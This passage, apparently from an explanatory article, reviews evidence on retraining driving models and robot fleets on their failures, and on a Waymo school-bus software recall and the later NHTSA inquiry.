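The share of collision-free plans could also be misleading. When Luo and colleagues left out matching scenes without a pedestrian, collision-free plans rose to 94.4%, but the model had learned to brake almost everywhere, and its progress score on empty roads fell from 0.67 to 0.22. With a second model, AutoVLA, the repair raised collision-free plans from 26.1% to 57.9%. But when the model's plans steered the car in the simulator, the repaired version hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of runs, compared with 35.6% before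 the repair. Further training in that setting reduced this to 12.3%.

Finally, the researchers put ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed safely in one of five trials and the repaired model in four of five. If the repair had no effect, a difference at least that large in its favour would still occur about one time in ten. In simulation, a version with further training had passed safely in 85.9% of runs instead of 42.9%, but on the track it did so in only two of five trials. The researchers didn't run the track test with a model trained on the equally divided data, so we don't know whether targeting made any difference there.

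Repeated repairs also interfered with each other somewhat. After the researchers trained the repaired ReCogDrive to obey stop signs, its rate of collision-free plans for pedestrians fell from 76.5% to 73.3%. The model stopped correctly before the line in 35.8% of cases, compared with 66.7% when the stop-sign training started from the original model.

### Robots that share their failures

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a repair loop on up to 96 real two-armed robots, which practised tasks such as folding a shirt or packing a phone into its box. Operators reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure. After a failure, the system took up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end of the attempt. It then searched all the robots' successful attempts for the closest matches, typically keeping ten, and reweighted the training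 data so that it trained on those more often.

The average success rate across five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. The success rate on phone packing, with 96 robots, rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. These figures come from 120 attempts per task on two robots that had not been used to collect training data, so the improvement carried over to other machines of the same model.

The best evidence for targeting comes from a smaller run with 16 robots. Training on the successes that matched failures gave 86.7% success on phone packing. Sampling all successes equally gave 64.2%, which was worse than no further training. However, the researchers used the settings that worked best for the full method, and changing other settings lowered that method's success to as little as 57.5%, so equal sampling might have done better with settings chosen for it.

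More experience also raised success, from 86.7% with 16 robots to 98.3% with 96, for the same collection time per robot. There was no control with 96 robots, so we can't tell how much targeting still contributed. The robots were also tested on the same tasks they had practised, under staged conditions, so the results don't show whether a repair to phone packing would help with anything else.

### A fix in everyday service

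Evidence from everyday service is harder to interpret. Some Waymo robotaxis stopped for school buses but then drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo finished updating the affected cars in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles and said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Public accounts describe the fix as a software update, which may or may not have involved retraining on the failures.

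This doesn't show that the fix failed. The total number of incidents isn't public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the three months before an update and 30 in the eleven months after it. Most of the incidents would have happened after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen by almost 60%. Even then, school holidays or different routes might explain the fall.

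To judge the update, we would need the number of violations per stopped bus before and after it, and a comparison with similar cars still running the old software. Waymo could have made that comparison by updating its cars in random order over a few weeks, but that would have left a known safety fault in some cars for longer.
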